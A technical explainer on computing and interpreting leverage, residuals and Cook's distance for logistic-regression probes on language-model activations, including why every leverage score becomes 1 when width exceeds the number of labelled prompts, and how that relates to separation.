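# Leverage in logistic-regression probes when activations have more dimensions than there are labelled prompts

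## Logistic-regression probes and what leverage measures

A logistic-regression probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, usually to predict some property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. The language model stays frozen during training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, which makes probes attractive to outside auditors with access to a model's internals.

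With so few examples, a handful of prompts may largely determine where the classifier's boundary falls. Leverage is the standard measure of how much each data point can influence a fitted model. Statisticians developed it for linear regression and later extended it to logistic regression, mostly for datasets with many more data points than dimensions. Probe datasets often have many more dimensions than data points. When an activation vector has at least as many coordinates as there are labelled prompts, the classical leverage score generally equals 1 for every prompt, so it can't be used to rank them. A ridge-adjusted version, which accounts for the penalty usually used to fit probes, still gives different prompts different scores.

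### From a prompt to a row of numbers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector of d numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds its output to this vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and d its width. An activation vector is the value of the residual stream at one layer.

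A prompt has many tokens, but the probe needs one vector per prompt, so the researcher has to pick one token's vector or combine several. Tsatsos averages the vectors at the last 8 tokens. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, takes the vector at the last token of the prompt. Each prompt also has a label y_i, which is 0 or 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) assembles 113 datasets of this form. Their prompts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the labels record, for example, whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence entails another. Whatever the prompts' lengths, n labelled prompts become a matrix X with n rows and d columns, plus a list of n labels.

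### The training objective

The probe has one coefficient for each coordinate, and together these form a vector β. For prompt i, with activation vector x_i, the probe computes the score x_iᵀβ and converts it to a fitted probability that the label is 1:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−x_iᵀβ))

Most probes also add a constant to every score, which amounts to an extra column of ones in X. The logistic loss for a prompt is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Training minimises the summed loss plus a ridge penalty:

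L(β) = Σ_i [−y_i log p_i − (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + (λ/2)‖β‖²

Here ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients, and λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages large ones. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

λβ = Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_i

The trained weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations, where each activation's coefficient is proportional to the difference between the prompt's label and its fitted probability.

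Without the penalty, the problem has no unique solution when d exceeds n. Some directions in activation space are then perpendicular to all n training vectors, so adding any multiple of one to β leaves every training score unchanged. The penalty selects one solution and keeps β finite when some hyperplane classifies every training prompt correctly. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a situation close to this as typical of probing.

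Papers scale the penalty differently, so interpreting a value of λ requires knowing which scale was used. Gao and colleagues average the loss over prompts instead of summing it, so their λ must be multiplied by n to match the objective above. The scikit-learn library multiplies the loss by a parameter C, which makes λ equal to 1/C. Tsatsos keeps the library's default of C = 1, so λ = 1.

### How many prompts, how many dimensions

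In three experiments from 2026, probes are trained on few labelled prompts relative to the number of activation dimensions. Tsatsos trains probes to distinguish safe from unsafe requests in four models, using 450 prompts that pair questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones in similar words. Jalal-Kamali uses 100 prompts, labelled by whether Llama-3.3-70B answers or asks for clarification. *Before the Choice* (2026) trains on 2,625 cases. Its labels are arbitrary strings, some several tokens long, so the task differs from the binary one above, but there is the same shortage of data.

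| Experiment | Width d | Training examples n | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | 3,584 to 5,120 | 450 | 8 to 11 |
| Jalal-Kamali | 8,192 | 100 | 82 |
| *Before the Choice* | 5,376 | 2,625 | 2 |

Cross-validation widens the gap further because it repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. Each probe trains on 375 or 400 prompts in Tsatsos's eight-fold evaluation and on about 80 in Jalal-Kamali's five-fold evaluation.

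Some datasets are larger. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 50,000 ordinary sentences, makes an ungrammatical copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens, and trains on 80% of the result. This gives up to 80,000 examples, far more than the width of a single layer in the models studied. The dataset could be this large because a program generates the labels. When people or a panel of models must judge each prompt, a few hundred examples are more usual, and Gao and colleagues describe a width comparable to or greater than the number of examples as a common setting for probes.

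Jalal-Kamali notes that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, because some β can produce any set of 100 scores if the 100 activation vectors are linearly independent. A good fit to the training data is therefore not evidence of a signal, so Jalal-Kamali measures accuracy only on held-out prompts and compares it with 200 reruns on shuffled labels. The probe reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show which of the 100 prompts the fitted boundary depends on.

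### Leverage in least squares

Leverage is easiest to understand in ordinary linear regression, where the response y_i can be any number and the fit minimises the sum of squared errors. If the columns of X are linearly independent, the solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Multiplying by X gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Xβ̂ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because multiplying y by H gives ŷ ("y-hat"). Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the responses. The leverage of observation i, written h_i, is the weight of its own response in its own fitted value, and it is the i-th diagonal entry of H. If y_i rises by one unit and nothing else changes, ŷ_i rises by h_i.

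Leverage always lies between 0 and 1. H is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (HH = H), because fitting a set of values that already lie on the fitted surface changes nothing. Written out for a diagonal entry, HH = H becomes

h_i = h_i² + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij²

The right-hand side is at least h_i², so h_i ≥ h_i², which means h_i lies between 0 and 1. If h_i = 1, the other terms in the sum must be zero, and the fitted value equals the observation's own response, whatever that response is.

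The leverages also have a fixed total. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal, does not change when one moves a factor from the front of a product to the back, so

Σ_i h_i = trace(X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = trace((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = trace(I_d) = d

When the columns of X are linearly dependent, XᵀX has no inverse, but H still exists as the projection onto the span of the columns. Its trace is the rank of X, the number of linearly independent columns, so the average leverage is the rank divided by n. With 450 observations and 9 independent features, the average is 0.02, and an observation with leverage 0.3 stands out. With 360 independent features, the average is 0.8, and no observation can exceed it by more than 0.2 because leverage cannot exceed 1.

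With a single feature and no intercept, XᵀX is just the sum of the squared feature values, and the formula reduces to

h_i = x_i² / Σ_j x_j²

Suppose four observations have x = 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their squares add up to 50, and dividing each square by 50 gives leverages of 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.72. The leverages sum to 1, the rank of a matrix with one nonzero column. The observation at x = 6 has almost three quarters of the total because it is farthest from zero, where a small change in slope moves the line the most.

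Leverage in least squares doesn't depend on the responses, so one can compute it for every prompt before collecting any labels. This isn't possible in logistic regression, because the calculation weights each prompt by an amount that depends on its fitted probability.

### Leverage, residual and influence

Leverage measures how much an observation could move the fit, though an observation with high leverage may not move it at all. The residual, e_i = y_i − ŷ_i, is the misfit that remains after fitting. Influence is how much the fit actually changes when one deletes the observation and refits. The four observations above show how much these three quantities can differ. If the responses are 1, 2, 3 and 6, a line through the origin with slope 1 fits perfectly. We can then lower one response by 5 to imitate a recording error.

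| Responses | Observation | Leverage | Residual | Slope with it | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | x = 6 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error at x = 6 | x = 6 | 0.72 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Error at x = 1 | x = 1 | 0.02 | −4.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With no error, the observation at x = 6 has high leverage but no influence, because the other three observations already imply the same line. An error of 5 at that point lowers the slope from 1.0 to 0.4, while an error of the same size at x = 1 lowers it only to 0.9. The error that changes the slope more leaves the smaller residual. The line moves most of the way towards the bad response at x = 6, leaving a residual of only −1.4 there. In the same fit, the correct observation at x = 3 has a residual of 1.8, so anyone looking for errors by sorting the residuals by size would inspect it first.

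In least squares, including observation i changes its own fitted value by exactly h_i e_i / (1 − h_i), provided h_i is below 1. For the error at x = 6, the change is 0.72 × (−1.4) / 0.28 = −3.6, from 6 without the observation to 2.4 with it. An observation therefore needs both leverage and a nonzero residual to have a large influence.

For someone auditing a probe, leverage is mainly a guide to which labels are most worth checking. Labels usually contain some errors. Jalal-Kamali's come from a vote among language models, and when the same judges saw a sample of 216 responses again under identical instructions, they reproduced 96.3% of the original labels. If that rate held for the 100 prompts behind the probe, about four labels would differ on a second pass, and the effect on the probe would depend heavily on which four. Wang and colleagues have noisier data in one respect. A language model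 that checked 5,000 sampled pairs agreed that 93.72% of the altered sentences were ungrammatical, leaving about 6% in doubt. But a single wrong label among tens of thousands can do little to change a probe.

A probe's residuals are the differences y_i − p_i, and large ones point to prompts that are hard for the probe to classify or are mislabelled. Residuals become less useful as d grows past n, because a lightly penalised probe can fit nearly every training label, right or wrong, leaving only small residuals.

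Influence is the most relevant measure for deciding whether to trust a result, because an auditor wants to know whether the probe would have come out differently without a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training examples, refitted, and compared the resulting weight vectors by cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For logistic probes with a preset penalty, the median similarity across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.81. Tuning the penalty raised it to 0.90. Jalal-Kamali fitted a ridge-regularised direction separately on two halves of the 100 prompts and found a cosine of only 0.29 between them, although both directions separated the held-out prompts well. Because these experiments remove many prompts at once, they show that the direction depends on the sample but not which prompts are responsible. Finding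 those by brute force takes one refit per prompt, or 450 refits for each layer of each model in a study of Tsatsos's size.

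## How to compute Pregibon's leverage, and how it depends on fitted probabilities

In least squares, the hat matrix maps the responses to the fitted values, and its diagonal gives the effect of deleting any observation without a refit. Logistic regression has no such matrix because the fitted probabilities are a nonlinear function of the coefficients, which have no closed formula and are found by iteration. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) built a substitute from the last iteration, which is itself a least-squares fit and so has a hat matrix.

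The classical version of Pregibon's leverage assumes an unpenalized fit with a unique, finite coefficient vector β. The number of activation dimensions d therefore cannot exceed the number of labelled prompts n, and no hyperplane can separate the labels perfectly.

### The weighted hat matrix

With λ = 0, the first derivative of the summed loss with respect to β is −Xᵀ(y − p), where y and p are the vectors of labels and fitted probabilities. The second derivative is XᵀWX, where W is a diagonal matrix with entries w_i = p_i(1 − p_i). The weight w_i is the curvature of the loss at prompt i. It is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5, 0.09 when p_i is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p_i is 0.99.

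Newton's method improves a current β by dividing the first derivative by the second:

β_new = β + (XᵀWX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − p)

The same step can be written as

β_new = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWz, with z_i = x_iᵀβ + (y_i − p_i)/w_i

This is the solution to a weighted least-squares problem, in which β_new minimises Σ_i w_i(z_i − x_iᵀβ_new)². The working response z_i is the prompt's current logit, x_iᵀβ, plus its residual divided by w_i. The division converts the residual from units of probability to units of logit, because w_i is also the rate at which p_i rises with the logit. A prompt with p_i = 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, so its working response is 3.3 if its label is 1 and −7.8 if its label is 0.

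W and z depend on β, so the software recomputes them after each step and solves again until β stops changing. This procedure is called iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS).

At the final step, multiplying each row of X and each working response by √w_i turns the weighted problem into an ordinary one. *Influence Sketching* (2016), which concerns influential samples in large regressions, writes out the substitution: W^(1/2)X takes the place of X, and every diagnostic from linear regression becomes available. The hat matrix is then

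H = W^(1/2)X(XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀW^(1/2)

and its i-th diagonal entry is the leverage of prompt i:

h_i = w_i x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i

Breheny points out in *GLM Residuals and Diagnostics* that this H is symmetric and HH = H. The results for least squares therefore carry over, so each h_i lies between 0 and 1, and the h_i sum to d. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves every h_i unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

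One fits the model, computes p_i and w_i, multiplies row i of X by √w_i, and takes a thin QR decomposition of the result. This factors W^(1/2)X into a matrix Q with orthonormal columns and a small triangular matrix. Since H = QQᵀ, h_i is the sum of the squared entries in row i of Q, and one can compute it without inverting XᵀWX or storing an n × n matrix. If the model has an intercept, X should include the column of ones before the weighting, and that column counts towards d. If the h_i don't sum to d, usually the columns are dependent or someone left the intercept out.

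Statistical packages can compute leverage with less work, because they already compute (XᵀWX)⁻¹, the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients, to get standard errors. SAS's manual page *The LOGISTIC Procedure* gives leverage in terms of this matrix. Pregibon called the diagnostics "free for the asking" because packages already have the matrix.

*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) uses h_i for x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i, without the weight that multiplies this term in Pregibon's leverage. The two versions can rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

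### What the number means when labels are 0 or 1

In least squares, h_i is the share of an observation's own response in its fitted value. That reading fails here, since no matrix turns y into p. But h_i is still a rate of change. Suppose y_i could take any value between 0 and 1, and we raise it by a small amount δ. The new fit must again satisfy Xᵀ(y − p) = 0, so β moves by (XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i δ. The prompt's logit then moves by x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i δ, and its fitted probability by w_i times that, which is h_i δ. Hence

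∂p_i/∂y_i = h_i

*Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) defines leverage in general as the sensitivity of fitted values to changes in the outcome. *Power logit regression for modeling bounded data* (2022) uses the same derivative for a different family of models, calling it generalized leverage. Martín and Pardo (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Cook's distance in Logistic Regression Models*, state that the equality does not hold in logistic regression. The derivation above shows that it does hold for infinitesimal changes, but it fails for large ones, and a real label can only change by a whole unit, from 0 to 1 or back.

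The labels affect leverage only through β̂. At a given β, XᵀWX does not depend on y (Czado, 2004), so two sets of labels that led to the same β̂ would give the same leverages. Different labels usually give a different β̂, which changes every prompt's fitted probability and weight, so leverage in logistic regression describes a prompt's position relative to one fitted model.

### Diagnostics for deleting one observation

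The residual in the transformed least-squares problem is the Pearson residual:

r_i = (y_i − p_i)/√w_i

The denominator is the standard deviation of a label that equals 1 with probability p_i. A prompt with p_i = 0.9 has a Pearson residual of 0.33 if its label is 1 and −3 if its label is 0. Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, suggests looking more closely at any observation whose Pearson residual exceeds 2 in absolute value. For binary labels, this happens when the fitted probability of the recorded label is below 0.2.

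Fitting moves each p_i towards its own label, so the differences y_i − p_i vary less than the labels do. To first order, their variance is (1 − h_i)w_i, and the standardized residual corrects for this:

s_i = r_i/√(1 − h_i)

The correction is exact in least squares but approximate in logistic regression. The same correction applies to deviance residuals, which Breheny tends to prefer because their distribution is more symmetric. A prompt's deviance residual is the square root of twice its logistic loss, with the sign of y_i − p_i.

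The change in the coefficients comes from a single Newton step. Start at β̂, drop prompt i, and take one step towards the minimum for the remaining n − 1 prompts. At β̂ the vectors (y_j − p_j)x_j sum to zero over all the prompts, so without prompt i they sum to −(y_i − p_i)x_i. The curvature matrix loses the term w_i x_i x_iᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of what is left. The result is

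β̂ − β̂_(−i) ≈ (XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i (y_i − p_i)/(1 − h_i)

where β̂_(−i) is the estimate without prompt i. SAS divides each entry of this vector by the standard error of its coefficient and reports the results as DFBETAS.

With thousands of coefficients a single number per prompt is more convenient. Cook's distance supplies one in linear regression, and the logistic counterpart is

C_i = r_i² h_i/(1 − h_i)²

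It equals the squared length of the one-step change, with length defined by XᵀWX, so a shift counts for more in directions that the data determine well. Rodríguez divides by the number of coefficients, which doesn't affect the ranking. SAS also reports a version called CBAR with only one factor of 1 − h_i in the denominator, which can change the ranking when some leverages are high. Stata's version measures the effect of deleting an observation together with all others that have identical predictors, so duplicated prompts get a joint score.

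None of these statistics has a generally accepted threshold. SAS gives no cut-offs because the distributions are unknown. It recommends plotting the values and looking for ones that stand out. Martín and Pardo derive a large-sample distribution for Cook's distance, but it depends on h_i, so a common significance level would require a different threshold for each observation. Their argument also assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the number of observations grows, which is far from the situation of most probes.

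The one-step values are usually close to what a full refit would give, but according to Breheny they may be far off for observations with very large influence, which are the ones an auditor is looking for. The approximation is still often good enough to pick out candidates, and the auditor can then measure their influence with a few exact refits.

### How confidence lowers leverage

The leverage h_i is the product of w_i and the quadratic form x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i. The quadratic form grows with the prompt's distance from the origin (or roughly from the centre of the data, if there is an intercept), and w_i shrinks as the fitted probability approaches 0 or 1. These two effects often offset each other, because a prompt far out along β̂ also has a fitted probability near 0 or 1.

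An example with one feature and no intercept shows the trade-off. The five observations have activations 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the fitted slope is assumed to be 1, so each logit equals the activation. The leverage of observation i is w_i x_i² divided by the sum of w_j x_j² over all five observations, and that sum is 0.979.

| Activation x | Fitted p | Weight w | w·x² | Leverage | Unweighted leverage |
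|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 0.43 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

In least squares, the observation at x = 8 would have three quarters of the total leverage. In the logistic fit it has about 2%, the smallest share of the five, and the observation at x = 2 has the largest. From x = 4 to x = 8, the squared activation rises by a factor of 4, while the weight falls by a factor of about 53.

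The turning point occurs at the same fitted probability for any slope β. If η is the logit, then x = η/β, so w·x² is proportional to w·η². Setting the derivative of w·η² to zero gives η tanh(η/2) = 2, whose positive solution is η ≈ 2.4, or p ≈ 0.92. By symmetry there is a second peak at p ≈ 0.08. Leverage rises with distance from x = 0 up to these peaks and then falls, because the weight eventually shrinks exponentially while the squared distance grows only quadratically.

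The manuals' rule of thumb agrees with this calculation. According to the SAS manual, which cites Hosmer and Lemeshow's textbook on logistic regression, when a fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, the leverage may be greatly reduced and no longer indicates how far out the observation is. This may apply to most of a probe's training set, since a lightly penalized probe tends to give its training prompts probabilities near 0 or 1.

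With more than one feature, a prompt can be far from the others and still have p_i near 0.5, because the fitted probability depends only on its position along β̂. A prompt that is extreme in a direction perpendicular to β̂ can therefore keep nearly the maximum weight, and its leverage then reflects its full distance. Activation vectors have thousands of coordinates and β̂ is only one direction among them, whereas the five-point example has a single feature and so shows the damping at its strongest.

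A dataset that Pregibon used to illustrate the diagnostics contains both kinds of point. It records 39 tests of whether the blood vessels in the fingers constricted after a deep breath, with the rate and volume of the breath as predictors. The model uses the logarithms of both and an intercept, so the leverages sum to 3 and average 0.077. SAS's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* lists the results for all 39 cases. Four are below, with fitted probabilities calculated from the residuals.

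| Case | Log rate | Log volume | Fitted p | Pearson residual | Leverage | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −3.51 | 0.85 | 0.0000005 | −0.0007 | 0.00002 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 31 | −0.29 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.07 | 3.52 | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| 18 | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 2.91 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Case 32 has by far the most extreme rate, since the next lowest log rate is −0.92. An unweighted hat matrix on the same predictors gives it a leverage of about 0.59. Its weighted leverage is the lowest in the dataset, because the fitted probability of constriction for such a slow breath is almost 0. Case 31 has the highest weighted leverage. Its large volume raises the fitted probability and its slow rate lowers it, so the case is unusual but its fitted probability is still well away from 0 and 1.

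Cases 4 and 18 have the most influence on the coefficients, although their leverages are only slightly above average. In both, constriction occurred despite a fitted probability of about 0.1 or less. No other case has a C above 0.21. Case 31 has the highest leverage, but removing it would change the fit much less.

### Whether the damping is a defect

Some statisticians regard the loss of leverage at extreme probabilities as a flaw. *Diagnostics for Logistic Regression*, a teaching handout, calls leverage problematic as an index of outliers for this reason and recommends the quadratic form without the weight, which it writes as b. In the five-point example, b is 4 at x = 2 and 65 at x = 8, so it ranks the observations by distance, as unweighted leverage does. Martín and Pardo also report doubts about whether h_i is a suitable measure, and propose h_i/(1 − h_i) instead. Deleting a prompt increases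 the variance of its fitted logit by this proportion, which is 75% at x = 2 and 2% at x = 8. But h_i/(1 − h_i) rises whenever h_i rises, so it gives the same ranking and still falls at extreme probabilities.

The case for the damping is that the logistic loss is nearly flat at a prompt the model classifies correctly and confidently, so the prompt does little to determine β̂. One can check this by refitting the five observations with actual labels. No set of 0/1 labels gives a slope of exactly 1, but labelling the observation at x = 1 as 0 and the others as 1 comes close, with a slope of 0.81. The table shows the effects of deleting the observation at x = 8 and of changing its label.

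| Observation at x = 8 | Fitted slope | Fitted p at x = 8 | Leverage at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled 1 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| Deleted | 0.80 | 0.998 | n/a |
| Labelled 0 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

Deleting the most distant observation changes the slope by about 0.01, so its low leverage correctly reflects how little the fit depends on it. Changing its label, however, removes the relationship altogether. The leverage of 0.06 doesn't capture this because it is the derivative of the fitted probability with respect to the label, which describes only small changes. Extrapolating it to a full change of label from 1 to 0 would predict a fall of 0.06 in the fitted probability, but the actual fall is 0.62. As the slope flattens, the fitted probability at x = 8 moves closer to 0.5, so the weight there rises from 0.0015 to 0.24 and the leverage rises with it.

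So low leverage on a confident prompt is evidence that the probe would be much the same without that prompt, but not evidence that it would be much the same if the prompt's label had been different.

An auditor looking for labelling errors is in a different position, because any wrong label is already in the training data and has already affected the fit. Whether the error shows up in the residual or the leverage depends on how much other data there is. With five observations and the wrong label at x = 8, the residual there is −0.38, the smallest of the five in absolute value, so the error shows up in the leverage, which is 0.74. Now suppose each of the five original observations occurs 100 times and only one of the copies at x = 8 has the wrong label. The slope falls only to 0.76, the fitted probability at x = 8 stays at 0.998, and the error shows up in the residual instead. The mislabelled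 copy has a raw residual close to −1 and a Pearson residual of −21, while its leverage is 0.0008, below the average of 0.002.

Cook's distance detects the error in both cases. The Pearson residual has √w_i in its denominator and h_i has w_i as a factor, so the weight cancels from their product:

r_i² h_i = (y_i − p_i)² x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i

After the weight cancels, the squared raw residual times the undamped distance remains. In the dataset of 500, the mislabelled prompt has a C of 0.37, and the next highest value is about 0.003. Newsom (2025), in *Diagnostics*, cautions that extreme probabilities also affect the deletion statistics, because these are functions of leverage. The cancellation removes most of that concern for Cook's distance, where the weight appears only in the factor 1 − h_i, which is close to 1 for any strongly damped prompt.

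The five-observation case also shows how inaccurate the one-step formula can be. Starting from the fit with the wrong label, the formula estimates a slope of 0.52 without the observation at x = 8, but a full refit gives 0.80. The step has the right sign but is too short because it uses weights from the flattened fit, where every probability is near 0.5. For the correctly labelled observation, the one-step and exact slopes agree to three decimal places.

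Damping hides a wrong activation from all of these diagnostics when the prompt's label agrees with it. Case 32 in the breathing data is probably an example. According to the documentation for *vasoconstriction*, a copy of the dataset in the R package rpanel, the recorded rate of 0.03 seems to be a misprint for 0.30, the value in the original plots. The case has the lowest leverage of the 39 and a residual near zero. Deleting it would barely change the coefficients, so an analyst who wanted only those could ignore the misprint. Someone checking the data would want to find it, and the case's unweighted leverage of 0.59 makes that easy.

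A similar error in a probe dataset might be an activation taken from the wrong token, with an unusually large norm and a confident score on the correct side of the boundary. Weighted leverage is poorly suited to finding this error, and a plot of the activation norms would be a better start.

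## How to tell when leverage has stopped distinguishing examples

Damping lowers the leverage of confidently classified prompts, but the scores still differ between prompts. When the activations have enough dimensions, every prompt has a leverage of exactly 1, whatever its activation vector, label or fitted probability. Leverage becomes hard to use before that point, first because the scores cluster below 1, and then because the unpenalized fit used to compute them no longer exists.

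### Why every score becomes 1

Let A = W^(1/2)X, the matrix of activations with row i multiplied by √w_i. At any finite β, every fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every w_i is positive. Multiplying rows by positive numbers doesn't change a matrix's rank, so if X has rank n, A does too. Since the columns of A have n entries each, they then span all of n-dimensional space. H is the projection onto that span, so it leaves every vector unchanged. Therefore H = I, and h_i = 1 for every prompt.

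When X is square, the formula for H gives the same result directly:

H = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ = AA⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹Aᵀ = I

When X has more than n columns, AᵀA has no inverse, but the projection still exists and is still the identity.

An intercept adds a column of ones to the d columns of activations, so X can reach rank n when d = n − 1. With 450 prompts, 449 coordinates can be enough, and the narrowest model in Tsatsos's study has 3,584.

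A prompt has leverage 1 exactly when its row of X is not a linear combination of the other rows. Some β then gives this prompt a nonzero score and every other prompt a score of zero, so the probe can fit this prompt's label without changing the other prompts' scores. This happens, for example, when a prompt is the only one with a nonzero value of some feature. If all n rows are linearly independent, every prompt has leverage 1.

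### Exceptions that look like information

Leverage scores can differ at large d if the rank of X is below n, but the differences may have little to do with influence. One cause is duplicate activation vectors. If k prompts have the same vector and the other rows are independent, each of the k prompts has a leverage of 1/k, because the probe must give them all the same logit and can match only the average of their working responses. Each prompt in a duplicated pair gets 0.5, while every other prompt gets 1. Repeated prompts cause duplicates, and the choice of layer can too. Before the first layer has added anything, the vector at a token position usually encodes only the token, so prompts that end in the same token have the same last-token vector.

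Centring can also lower the rank. Subtracting the mean activation from every row makes the rows sum to zero, so without an intercept the rank is at most n − 1. If it is exactly n − 1, the columns of A span everything except the direction whose i-th entry is 1/√w_i, and the leverages are

h_i = 1 − (1/w_i) / Σ_j (1/w_j)

When activations are mean-centred and the probe has no intercept, leverage differs between prompts only because their weights differ. Each weight is p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's fitted probability. With equal weights, each of 450 prompts scores 0.998. Unequal weights can make the scores look informative. For example, if 99 prompts have a fitted probability of 0.9 and one has 0.999, the 99 score 0.995 each and the other scores 0.52. This ranking reflects only how confident the probe is about each prompt. Adding an intercept restores the direction that centring removed,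 and every score becomes 1.

### Crowding below the limit

A leverage score cannot exceed 1, so the closer the mean leverage (the rank of X divided by n) gets to 1, the less any score can exceed the mean. The table shows this for a width of 4,096, ignoring the intercept.

| Prompts n | Mean leverage | Cut-off 2d/n | Highest possible score relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 times |
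| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 2.4 times |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 1.2 times |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 2.00 | equal |

A common rule flags any observation whose leverage is more than twice the average, so the cut-off is 2d/n for n prompts and d dimensions. Leverage cannot exceed 1, but the cut-off does once d passes n/2. With 450 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 18. A script that applies the rule will then report no high-leverage prompts in any dataset, which is easy to mistake for a clean result.

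At n = 5,000 the leverages may also lie close together. If the activations were independent Gaussian vectors with equal weights, the leverages would have a standard deviation of about 0.008, so nearly all would fall between 0.80 and 0.84. Real activations are less regular and should give a wider spread, mostly on the low side, because leverage cannot exceed 1, which is only 0.18 above the mean.

Small differences in leverage near 1 can still matter, because the deletion formulas divide by 1 − h_i. For example, 1/(1 − h_i) is 5 at a leverage of 0.80 and 10 at 0.90. So as long as the rank is clearly below n, the order of the leverage scores may be worth looking at even when a fixed cut-off is useless. For logistic regression, though, this assumes a fitted model from which to take the weights.

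### Separation

If some β gives every prompt labelled 1 a positive score and every prompt labelled 0 a negative one, the data are completely separated. If no β does this, but some nonzero β puts no prompt on the wrong side of the boundary and leaves some exactly on it, the separation is quasi-complete. Otherwise, the data overlap. The unpenalized logistic-regression estimate exists only if the data overlap, a theorem that Candès and Sur credit to Albert and Anderson.

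Complete separation leaves no estimate because scaling up a β that separates the labels always reduces the loss. If β gives a prompt a score of size m on the correct side, multiplying β by a constant c makes that prompt's loss log(1 + exp(−cm)), which gets smaller as c grows. The total loss therefore falls towards zero but never reaches it, so no finite β minimises it. Gao and colleagues point out that an optimizer on such data can return very large, numerically unstable coefficients.

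If X has rank n, separation is certain, because for any set of scores, some β produces it, including scores that have the correct sign for every prompt. If the rank is below n, separation depends on the labels and on the ratio d/n.

The simplest case is random labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points a hyperplane through the origin can separate. If no d of the points are linearly dependent, the share is the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. It is one half at d = n/2 and changes quickly on either side. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, gives an approximation for large samples, which in the notation used here is

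share ≈ ½[1 + erf((2d − n)/√(2n))]

With 450 prompts, about 1% of labellings are separable at d = 200 and about 99% at d = 250. The threshold is d/n = 1/2, which is also where the 2d/n cut-off reaches 1, but the two results are otherwise unrelated.

Labels that depend on the activations are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for Gaussian activations and labels drawn from a logistic model. It depends on only two numbers, the model's true intercept β₀ and the standard deviation γ₀ of the rest of the true logit. As n and d grow in proportion, the probability that the estimate exists tends to 1 if d/n is below

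min over t₀, t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²]

and to 0 if d/n is above it. Y is the label, coded as +1 or −1. One can rotate the activation space so that a single coordinate carries all the signal, and V is Y times that coordinate. Z is independent standard normal noise, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero.

With no signal and balanced labels, the minimum is 1/2, which matches Cover's result. It falls as either β₀ or γ₀ grows in magnitude, and approaches zero as the signal strength goes to infinity. So a concept that the activations encode very clearly may be separable even when n is many times d.

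Label imbalance alone changes the threshold considerably. If 90% of the labels are positive and the activations carry no information about them, the threshold for d/n is 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this by simulating 50 datasets of 4,000 examples for each setting. At 90% positive labels, the estimate existed in every dataset when d/n was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28. With 4,000 prompts, the predicted threshold corresponds to a width of about 1,020, much narrower than the residual streams in the probing experiments above.

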